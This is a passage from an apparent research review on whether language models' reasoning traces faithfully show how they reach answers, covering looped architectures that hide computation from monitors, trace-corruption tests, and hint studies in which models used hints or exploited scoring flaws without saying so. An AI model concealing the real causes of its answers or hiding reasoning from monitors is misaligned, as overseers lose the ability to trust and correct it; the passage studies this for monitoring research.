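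An upper bound can still show that a model needs its trace if a task requires more consecutive steps than the bound allows. But this depends on knowing the minimum number of steps for the task, which is easy to overestimate, as the cup game shows.

The measure also relies on the assumption that people can read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that models learn to write by imitating human text, so they should use words roughly as humans do. They concede that rewarding a model for its answers during training weakens this argument, because it also pushes the trace to be useful to the model.

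### The trace as stored state

A trace can carry the computation forward without being a good account of it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose to treat it as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one round of computing leaves for the next. If S₀ is the user's input, M is one run of the model and ⊕ joins a token to the end of the text, then

S(k + 1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

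"State over Tokens" compares the model to a person who is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, but they could do several calculations in their head before adding each word. They could also use private abbreviations, which a visitor might misread.

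The analogy understates how much information the model retains, because attention also gives it access to activations computed at earlier tokens. But if a result in those activations hasn't been written out, the model can use it only in layers above the one that produced it, so such results alone cannot sustain a long chain of steps.

The main example in *State over Tokens* is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which count such things as the ways to arrange matching brackets. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

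C(n) = C(0)·C(n − 1) + C(1)·C(n − 2) + … + C(n − 1)·C(0), with C(0) = 1

The program computes one number per round and adds it to the list, which runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. In the last round it computes 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42. The written numbers are causes of the answer, so if someone changes the 14 to 15 before the last round, the program will write 44.

The list is still incomplete because it omits the multiplications and additions. It also doesn't show which method the program used, since another method would produce the same list by computing each number from the previous one alone, for example by multiplying 14 by 3 to get 42. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that computes two numbers per round and writes only the second, which would leave just 1, 5 and 42.

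Changing a number in the trace can sometimes show which calculation the program uses when reading the trace can't. Changing the 5 to 6 while leaving the 14 alone would turn 42 into 44 if the program uses the full formula, but would have no effect if it only multiplies the last number by 3.

A reader can also misunderstand what the trace does contain. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program subtracts 10 from the last number to report 42. Every number in this list is wrong if read literally, but the program depends on the list as much as before. A researcher who didn't know about the added 10 could still discover that dependence, because changing the 24 to 25 would again change the answer to 44.

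Levy and colleagues rightly remark that it would be odd to call 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of how the program computed 42. But the numbers can still be the basis of the answer, since 42 follows from them and the program used them to get it. So a trace that leaves out most of the computation may still show what the answer is based on. The shifted code is a bigger problem, because what the model uses no longer matches what people read.

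The example proves that such codes are possible, but not that language models use them. A model trained on human text is unlikely to write 24 to represent 14. But models can answer well after training on irrelevant or wrong traces, so a trace's usefulness doesn't always depend on the meaning people read in it.

### Designs that bypass the page

Other designs can feed results from later layers back to earlier ones without passing them through a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give formulas for how fast the opaque serial depth of several designs can grow, where L is the number of layers, D the number of activations at one position and T the length of the text. The last column evaluates these formulas for a model the size of Gemma 3 1B at its maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The values ignore constant factors, so only the ratios between them are meaningful.

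| Design | Depth grows no faster than | At the size of Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) | 676 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 361,000 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 hidden steps | 1,000 × L(log T + log D) | 676,000 |

A recurrent network passes its hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of steps can be as long as the text. A model that does latent reasoning feeds its final activations back in as input instead of choosing a token. The formula for this case assumes that nobody can read those activations. If a model can also store activations in a permanent memory and work on them again later, no combination of L, T and D limits the depth.

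The depth figure for recurrent models can be far too high. Redwood Research points out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, usually runs one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. Mamba's true depth is therefore only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer.

A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers, or blocks, twice. That makes 44 block applications, the same as in a model with 44 different blocks, but the blocks have about half as many weights to store. Its developers found that a third pass brought little improvement for the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 applications.

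An experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters passes each token through far more blocks by repeating some of them. It has two opening blocks, four that it repeats and two closing ones, so with 64 loops each token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 blocks. Its score on a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday scenes levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops.

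Looping does not by itself remove the written trace. As Raschka's account makes clear, the loops add computation before each token, and the tokens can still spell out a trace. Kahn (2026) was therefore wrong to write in *Fortune* that the final answer is a looped model's only readable output (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*). If a model runs through all its layers k times per token, its opaque serial depth is k times as great but still limited.

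That limit depends on Nanbeige storing the activations from its two passes separately, so that the first pass at a new token reads only first-pass results from earlier tokens. If the passes shared one store, the first pass could also read second-pass results from earlier tokens. Late-stage results could then feed back into early stages at every token, and a hidden chain could grow with the text even if each token got only two passes. When Nanbeige's developers tried a shared store, the model performed worse.

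The *full-bandwidth transformer*, from August 2026, is designed to open such a route. It mixes the final activations at one token into the input for the next. According to Raschka's summary, a small base model with this feature wrote shorter traces on math problems without losing accuracy, but its traces were no longer shorter once it had learned to follow instructions.

### GPT-6 Astra

Early in September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, another name for looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that this, if true, "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a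 factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, writing after the release, still considered looping very likely, though it had not been officially confirmed. He notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model that simply has more ordinary blocks.

If the statement is accurate, Astra is far from reasoning for thousands of hidden steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that this is reassuring and that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and may not be the best comparison. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. It estimates that the depth of ordinary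 transformers doubles only every three to four years.

Greenblatt also worries that a company could use few loops for now and easily increase the number later. With an ordinary transformer, a company can increase depth only by adding layers and training them. It is less clear whether more loops would help. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the largest published looped model uses only two loops, and some models become unpredictable when they run more loops than they had in training.

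Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether bounds of this size mean anything. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if every chain of more than 100,000 operations includes readable words. He estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times without producing readable words and still qualify. He counts much coarser operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked experts in circuit complexity about the question, reports that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low, and calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound".

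The cup game supports Irving. Combining shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million, so a limit of several hundred rounds would not rule out any shuffling game that anyone could write down. Some other problems have no known shortcut like this, and a limit in the hundreds could still force a model to write out steps for those. But nobody can tell from the limit alone which kind of problem a given piece of reasoning resembles.

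Measuring what a model can do without writing a trace avoids this difficulty. In one informal test, Astra had to give the final value of a variable after a long list of small calculations, such as subtracting one variable from another. It could handle about four times as many calculations as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4, while still getting half the answers right. Astra turned out to be guessing some of the values from statistical patterns instead of doing every step. On new versions of the test designed to prevent this, its lead over the other models was still about threefold.

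One of the new versions consisted entirely of swaps between variables, so it is another cup game. If Astra combines swaps in pairs, making the list three times as long adds fewer than two rounds, which it could handle with no more depth than its predecessors. If it follows the swaps one at a time, it needs either three times the depth or a way to fit more swaps into each layer. We can't tell from the scores which of these is true. OpenAI also hasn't published how Astra stores its activations, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden route from late stages back to early ones.

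When Astra writes a trace, it also tends to need fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy. Raschka attributes this mainly to greater ability, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. He points to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol that uses 80% more tokens for similar results, although nobody has suggested that Sol hides its reasoning. Whatever the cause, the range of problems that models can solve without writing is growing. For any problem in that range, the architecture gives no reason to think that the trace produced the answer, even if the trace is flawless.

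## Experiments that alter the trace

Researchers can test whether a model used its reasoning trace by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Most later work of this kind follows the approach of Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut traces short, added mistakes to them, reworded them and replaced them with dots. Most of their tests used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

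### Cutting the trace short

Suppose the researcher stops the model after "17 × 20 = 340" and makes it answer at once. If it still outputs 408, it can reach the answer without writing the 68.

Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each question, cut each trace after every sentence, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

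A trace could also change the answer without improving it. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for a short text, accuracy fell from 71% to 66% when the model wrote a trace. Yet the model's answers depended on the trace more in HellaSwag than in four of the datasets where writing a trace raised accuracy.

If a model gives the same answer however early the researcher cuts its trace, this suggests post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the answer is already fixed inside the model. But the test measures what the model can do without the rest of its trace, and the model may still base its answer on the trace when it has all of it. Similarly, a pupil who knows 17 × 24 by heart can still work it out when a teacher asks for working, and give the calculated total even if it differs from the remembered one.

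*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses an extreme version of the test, replacing the whole trace with "..." and classing it as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it doesn't. These labels are too strong. A model that can get 408 with or without the trace counts as unfaithful, even if it added 340 and 68 when the trace supplied them. A model that wrote every number with 10 added, like the imaginary Catalan program, would count as faithful, although its trace would mislead anyone who read it.

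### Changing 68 to 58

Corrupting a step, as Hong and colleagues did, can reveal more than cutting the trace. If the 68 in 340 + 68 becomes 58, a model that adds the written numbers will get 398 instead of 408.

| What the model does next | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Answers 398 | It added the written numbers |
| Writes that 17 × 4 is really 68, then answers 408 | It noticed the error and repaired it on the page |
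| Answers 408 without comment | It ignored the 58, recalculated 68 internally, or already had 408 |
| Answers something else, such as 415 | The change disrupted its calculation in some other way |

In Lanham and colleagues' version, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the false figure, since it worked out 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Across the eight sets, the tasks ranked in almost the same order whether the researchers planted mistakes or cut the trace.

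The silent 408 is the hardest outcome to interpret. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied it in three of the most capable models at the time (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B). They collected correct traces for school-level word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, and reviewed the models' continuations by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the continuation mentioned an error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning one.

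All three models recovered more often when the researchers added 101 to a number than when they added 1. With the larger errors, GPT-4 announced more of its repairs and made fewer silent ones. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 mostly made more silent repairs. Telling the models to watch for mistakes led all three to announce more repairs.

How often GPT-4 recovered also depended on where the error appeared. It recovered most often when the wrong number contradicted an earlier correct one, as in "17 × 4 = 68, so 340 + 58". It recovered least often when the error appeared twice, as in "17 × 4 = 58, so 340 + 58". A researcher who puts 58 in both places is therefore more likely to get the answer 398 than one who puts it only in the second, and might conclude that the model relies more on its trace.

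When a model silently repairs a planted error, it is fair to call the altered trace unfaithful, since 340 + 58 does not equal 408. The repair is much weaker evidence that the original trace was unfaithful, because that trace had no error to repair. A model might check each written number against its own calculation and use the written one whenever they agree. Such a model would ignore the planted 58 without saying so, but would still have used the 68 it wrote itself. The repair may even depend on the trace, if the model read "17 × 4" there and multiplied again. Only the answer 398 clearly shows where the total came from, because it is the sum of 340 and the planted 58.

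### Rewording it

A trace could also help a model through something other than its meaning, such as a code hidden in the choice of words. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from the paraphrase. Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, so the traces' usefulness probably didn't depend on their exact wording.

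Paraphrasing can't detect every code. Rewording "17 × 4 = 68" as "four seventeens make 68" keeps the numbers, so a code in them would survive. Leaving the numbers out would remove the code, but also the calculation.

### Models that need the trace less

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often a model's answer changed when it could write a trace first. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. The researchers then had models add lists of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models relied less on their traces, and every model relied less on them for easier sums.

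This fits the earlier evidence that models rely on a trace when they need it. It also means a result for one model and task may not hold for another. The 2023 finding that traces rarely matter on elementary science questions is weak evidence about a model working at the limit of its ability.

### Resampling a sentence

Making a model answer early can miss the sentences that matter most. If a model writes "I'll split 24 into 20 and 4" and then has to answer immediately, that sentence may hardly affect the result, even though it determines everything the model would have written next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. They removed a sentence, had the model write on from that point 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only the replacements that differed in meaning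 from the original. The importance of a sentence S is

importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D[p ‖ q] = sum over answers a of p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

If the answers split 50:50 between 19 and 20 without the sentence and 90:10 with it, the sentence's importance is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If the sentence does not change the split, its importance is 0.

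The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences. Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, but sentences containing a plan or expressing doubt about earlier work mattered more when they let it continue.

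One problem was to find how many bits (binary digits) are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead. This led it to 419,430 and then to the correct answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence, although the model had not yet started the conversion. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this increase.

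Resampling, by contrast, can understate the importance of routine steps. If a researcher deletes "17 × 4 = 68", the model will probably write it again a sentence later, so the deletion will seem to have had no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) finds that reasoning models often bring back deleted ideas, and proposes measuring what happens when an idea stays out of the whole trace. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that several parts of a trace may each be enough to produce the answer. Removing any one of them then changes nothing, even though the model needs at least one.

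In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a trace they could remove. They replaced each step, let the model continue, and dropped the step if the new continuation still worked. With a 72-billion-parameter model, traces for school mathematics problems shrank from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while traces for AIME, a much harder competition, shrank only from 12.5 to 12.3. Accuracy did not fall on either, but this is weak evidence because the procedure used the correct answers to decide which traces to prune. The difference in length again suggests that traces contain more unnecessary text when the problem is easy.

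### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps in eleven open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, forced the model to answer straight after it, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score is the average size of the two changes:

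score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering the step "17 × 4 = 68" lowers the probability of 408 from 0.99 to 0.89 when the 340 is intact, and from 0.30 to 0.24 when the 340 is also wrong. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.10 + 0.06) = 0.08. The test with the wrong 340 is meant to catch steps that could support the answer by themselves but seem unnecessary because earlier steps already support it.

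The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces and asked for the answer again, the model did almost as well as before. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly made it do worse.

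These results are good evidence that traces contain much that the final answer doesn't need, but they don't show that the model ignored 30% to 60% of its reasoning. The method forces an immediate answer, so it can miss the effect of planning steps, the same problem that Bogdan and colleagues found. Nemotron also wrote the remaining steps while it could still read the ones that the researchers later removed, and those may have helped it.

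In one of the examples of a decorative step, the model has already simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then verifies the result. A check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged, so its lack of effect doesn't show that it was decorative. The altered-context condition provides a better test, which is whether a correct check leads the model to the right answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which the model wrote out a correct check but still gave the wrong answer that its corrupted earlier steps led to, so the check was decorative in those cases.

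### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* from a long trace for a geometry problem. One sentence in the trace is about a possible error in the problem setup, and a much later one is about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important, but the first made no difference to the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

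The researchers measured importance as advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V be the probability of reaching the original final answer from the text before a step, and Q the probability once the step is in place. Then

advantage = Q − V

The sentence about point A changed the probability by 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. The researchers estimated these probabilities by having the model finish 50 times from each point in its trace. Most of the traces came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with their long "thinking" mode switched off. A step counted as consequential if it almost certainly changed the probability by more than 0.1. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

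They then asked other language models to judge from the text which steps were consequential. No human readers took part. The best judge did better than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. When models were trained specifically for this task, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in traces that ended in a correct answer.

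The 2% figure is compatible with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that 40% to 70% of steps have at least some effect, and it doesn't show that the other 98% of the trace is idle. The two studies use very different thresholds, since a shift of one percentage point can make a step non-decorative but is far too small to make it consequential. They also measure different things. If a model always writes 68 correctly and then always gets 408, the probability of 408 is 1 both before and after that step, so the step's advantage is zero even though the model may have got 408 by adding the 68. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression, where a step can be indispensable and have no advantage.

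They are less careful when they conclude that switching on thinking mode in the smallest model means more of these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. But V measures how often the model succeeds when it can go on to write a full trace, so a model that reliably works out the answer in its trace would score just as high at the start as one that already knew it.

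### Training on dots

Researchers can also test whether a trace's meaning matters by replacing the trace with meaningless text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots of the same length and found that the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. The extra forward passes alone did not help the model, though it had probably seen few such strings in training.

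In 2024, researchers at New York University found that dots could work in place of a readable trace. Quanta Magazine quotes one of them, William Merrill, as saying that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. That is true, but dots can't carry results back to the first layer as written numbers can. They help by giving the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel.

### Training on the wrong traces

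Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. Their models had about 380 million parameters, started from random weights, and learned only to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number left. Each trace listed the cells that the algorithm considered and their costs, so a program could check every line.

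One model learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. A second learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces shuffled between mazes, and a third saw no traces. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, the one trained on shuffled traces 83.3%, and the one trained without traces 10.0%. The second model never wrote a valid trace. It also did better than the first on some unfamiliar types of maze. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised the second model's score to 99.5% and the first model's to 89.6%. The researchers got broadly similar results when they retrained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, on the same three kinds of data.

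Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test on word problems and got a different result. Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on synthetic problems of up to 15 operations, in which each quantity depends on others.

| Traces in training | Mazes solved | Word problems with 15 operations | Word problems with 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
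| Correct | 79.9% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would get about 15% of the word problems right, so the model with swapped traces had learned almost nothing about the longer ones. It did slightly worse than the model without traces, but it was nearly always right on problems with up to four operations. It could evidently do short calculations internally while writing about something else, but longer ones needed a trace that contained the intermediate results.

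It is less clear why swapped traces helped so much with mazes. They still contain general information about grids, such as which cells are neighbours. The solution is also a long list of moves, so the model can continue calculating as it writes the path. The maze result does not carry over to every task.

A trace can also be useful without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces with the tokens in the first 10% of sentences shuffled. It never wrote a valid trace, but it did as well as the model trained on clean traces, solving 83.9% of the 20-operation problems. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the score fell to 43.5%, still far above the 18.0% of the model trained without traces. The shuffled sentences kept their names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact, so the model still had much of what it needed.

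In the same models, a trace can suggest more planning than took place. A model trained on traces with no unnecessary steps rarely wrote any itself, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked for an earlier quantity instead, the model sometimes went on to calculate quantities that only the original question required.

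### Are traces reasoning at all?

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who worked on both training studies, concludes that nobody should call these traces reasoning. He and his colleagues accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers, but they deny that a user can read it as an argument that leads to the answer. They think people who read it this way will trust the answer more than they should.

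Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he suspects models do what he calls approximate retrieval, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning. On this hypothesis, the trace works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, and the exact words hardly matter as long as they make the right continuation more likely. He also finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

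The warning to users is well supported, because a correct answer can follow an invalid trace, and even models trained to find the important steps in a trace often fail to do so. The corruption tests are harder to reconcile with the mumbling hypothesis. Mumbled words might help the model produce 408, but that would not explain why changing 68 to 58 in the trace should change the answer to exactly 398. When Hong and colleagues altered partial products, the answers in many of their multiplication cases changed to match the altered numbers. Guessing is also not always easier than working step by step, since some calculations require more consecutive steps than the model's layers can perform.

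Kambhampati's critics also point to the size of the models. A large language model learns to write from human text before it is trained to reason, whereas a network trained only on mazes never learns what words mean to people. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative results from small, open models may not hold for the latest commercial ones. An earlier Apple study had found that reasoning models fail on harder puzzles, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed as the result of a training quirk that newer models don't have. But a model can solve harder puzzles without its trace becoming a better guide to how it solved them. Outsiders can't easily test the leading commercial models without the raw traces. Open models with hundreds of billions of parameters still produce decorative steps, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

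A more basic objection to generalizing from swapped traces is that they show that a model can learn to do without a meaningful trace, not whether a model that has one uses it. Someone could train a model to write the working for 13 × 25 when asked for 17 × 24, and still answer 408. That would prove that the model can answer without writing the intermediate products, 340 and 68, but another model that wrote them might still have added them to get its answer.

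The maze study itself contains a hint that the models made some use of the content of correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell when a small share of the traces were swapped, and recovered only as that share grew. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. But if the models had been ignoring the content of the correct traces, swapping a few of them should not have lowered accuracy.

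## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the model reports it

Changing the 68 in a trace can show whether the model added the written numbers, but it can't reveal an influence the trace never mentions. Suppose the user writes "my brother says it's 418". If the model answers 408 without the remark and 418 with it, the remark changed the answer, and a researcher can check whether the trace mentions the brother.

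Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added prompt features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the answers' positions or an authority figure's opinion. These features shifted the models' answers, but the traces never mentioned them.

### Six kinds of hint

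In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the test on reasoning models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's
- a claim that the model itself had chosen this answer before
- a visual pattern that singles out one option
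- metadata attached to the question that contains an answer
- grading code that reveals which answer will score
- a statement that the answer comes from unauthorised access to a system

Researchers infer that a model used a hint if it switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. But some switches happen by chance. If a model switches to the hinted option 20% of the time and to each of the other wrong options 2% of the time, about one in ten of the switches to the hinted option would probably have happened anyway. In those cases, it would be correct for the trace to leave out the hint.

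According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For more problematic hints, such as those involving unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

Claude's traces averaged 2,064 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes this as a sign that models put considerable effort into misleading justifications. A simpler explanation is that models write longer traces on harder questions and also mention hints less often on them. But the figures make it unlikely that Claude left out the hint for lack of space.

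Further reinforcement learning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. When the models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring to collect rewards for wrong answers, they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. One would expect this from training that rewards the answer whether or not the trace mentions where it came from.

### Open models in 2026

Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and by the main measure their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

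DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The choice of judge does affect the measured rate. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether a trace depended on the hint. Under a second method, any trace with telltale words such as "professor" counted as an acknowledgement, and only the rest went to a panel of three models.

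| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor without appearing to rely on him, even though the model had switched to his answer. For example, a trace might mention that the professor favours B, then present an independent check that arrives at B. The trace would include the cause of the answer but give the impression that it made no difference.

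Unlike Chen and colleagues, Young found that models reported the most improper hints most often. His version of the unauthorised-access hint included an instruction to use the information, so models may have mentioned it in some traces simply because they were following that instruction. Because the two studies disagree, it is hard to treat any single percentage as the rate at which reasoning models report hints.

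*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design. It includes only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for hint-related words, which appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a reply can do that without discussing the professor. The gap still matters to users who can't see the trace.

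### Does omitting a hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that these experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many activations, so any account in ordinary language has to leave most of it out.

They gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on these traces. The first was the filler test, which a trace passes if replacing it with "..." changes the answer. In many settings more than 20% of the traces passed, and the figure reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint. Among two larger models, it reached 72%.

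In the second test, the researchers retrain the model to forget one step of its trace and then ask it the question again without a trace. The trace counts as faithful if forgetting at least one of the steps changes the answer. For every task and hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could test this way counted as faithful.

Passing the filler test shows that the model needed the trace, not just the hint, to produce the answer. Passing the forgetting test is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the step's content, but retraining can also damage related knowledge, and a trace with many steps has many chances to pass.

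Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Suppose that n sampled responses give the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. The chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With metadata or black squares marking the answer, extra attempts made little difference.

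The 90% figure is much less impressive than it sounds. If only 13 of 100 responses mention the hint, a random selection of 16 will include at least one of them about 91% of the time. Someone who reads a single trace would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models were only occasionally faithful, the curves for different hints should have similar shapes. But a low enough starting rate also produces a nearly flat curve. If one response in 1,000 mentions the metadata, 16 attempts will include a mention only 1.6% of the time.

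The automatic judge is another weakness. Only 36% of the traces it counted as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. The findings of the filler and forgetting tests also held on traces that contained no hint words, but the sampling figures still depend on the judge.

The distinction holds despite these problems. A trace that gives only the arithmetic is incomplete if the model relied on both the arithmetic and the brother's remark, but unfaithful if it relied on the remark alone. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much the answer depended on the trace.

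### How much of the effect passes through the trace

Causal mediation can measure how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning trace. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20% of runs, but in 70% when the prompt adds that a professor favours B. The researcher then removes the hint from the prompt, keeps the traces from the hinted runs, and has the model answer from those traces.

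| Prompt | Trace | Model chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | From a run without the hint | 20% |
| With hint | From a run with the hint | 70% |
| Without hint | From a run with the hint | 55% |

The hint raises the rate by 50 points. The hinted traces produce 55 − 20 = 35 of those points even when the hint isn't in the prompt. The other 70 − 55 = 15 points appear only with the hint present, so this part of the effect doesn't pass through the trace.

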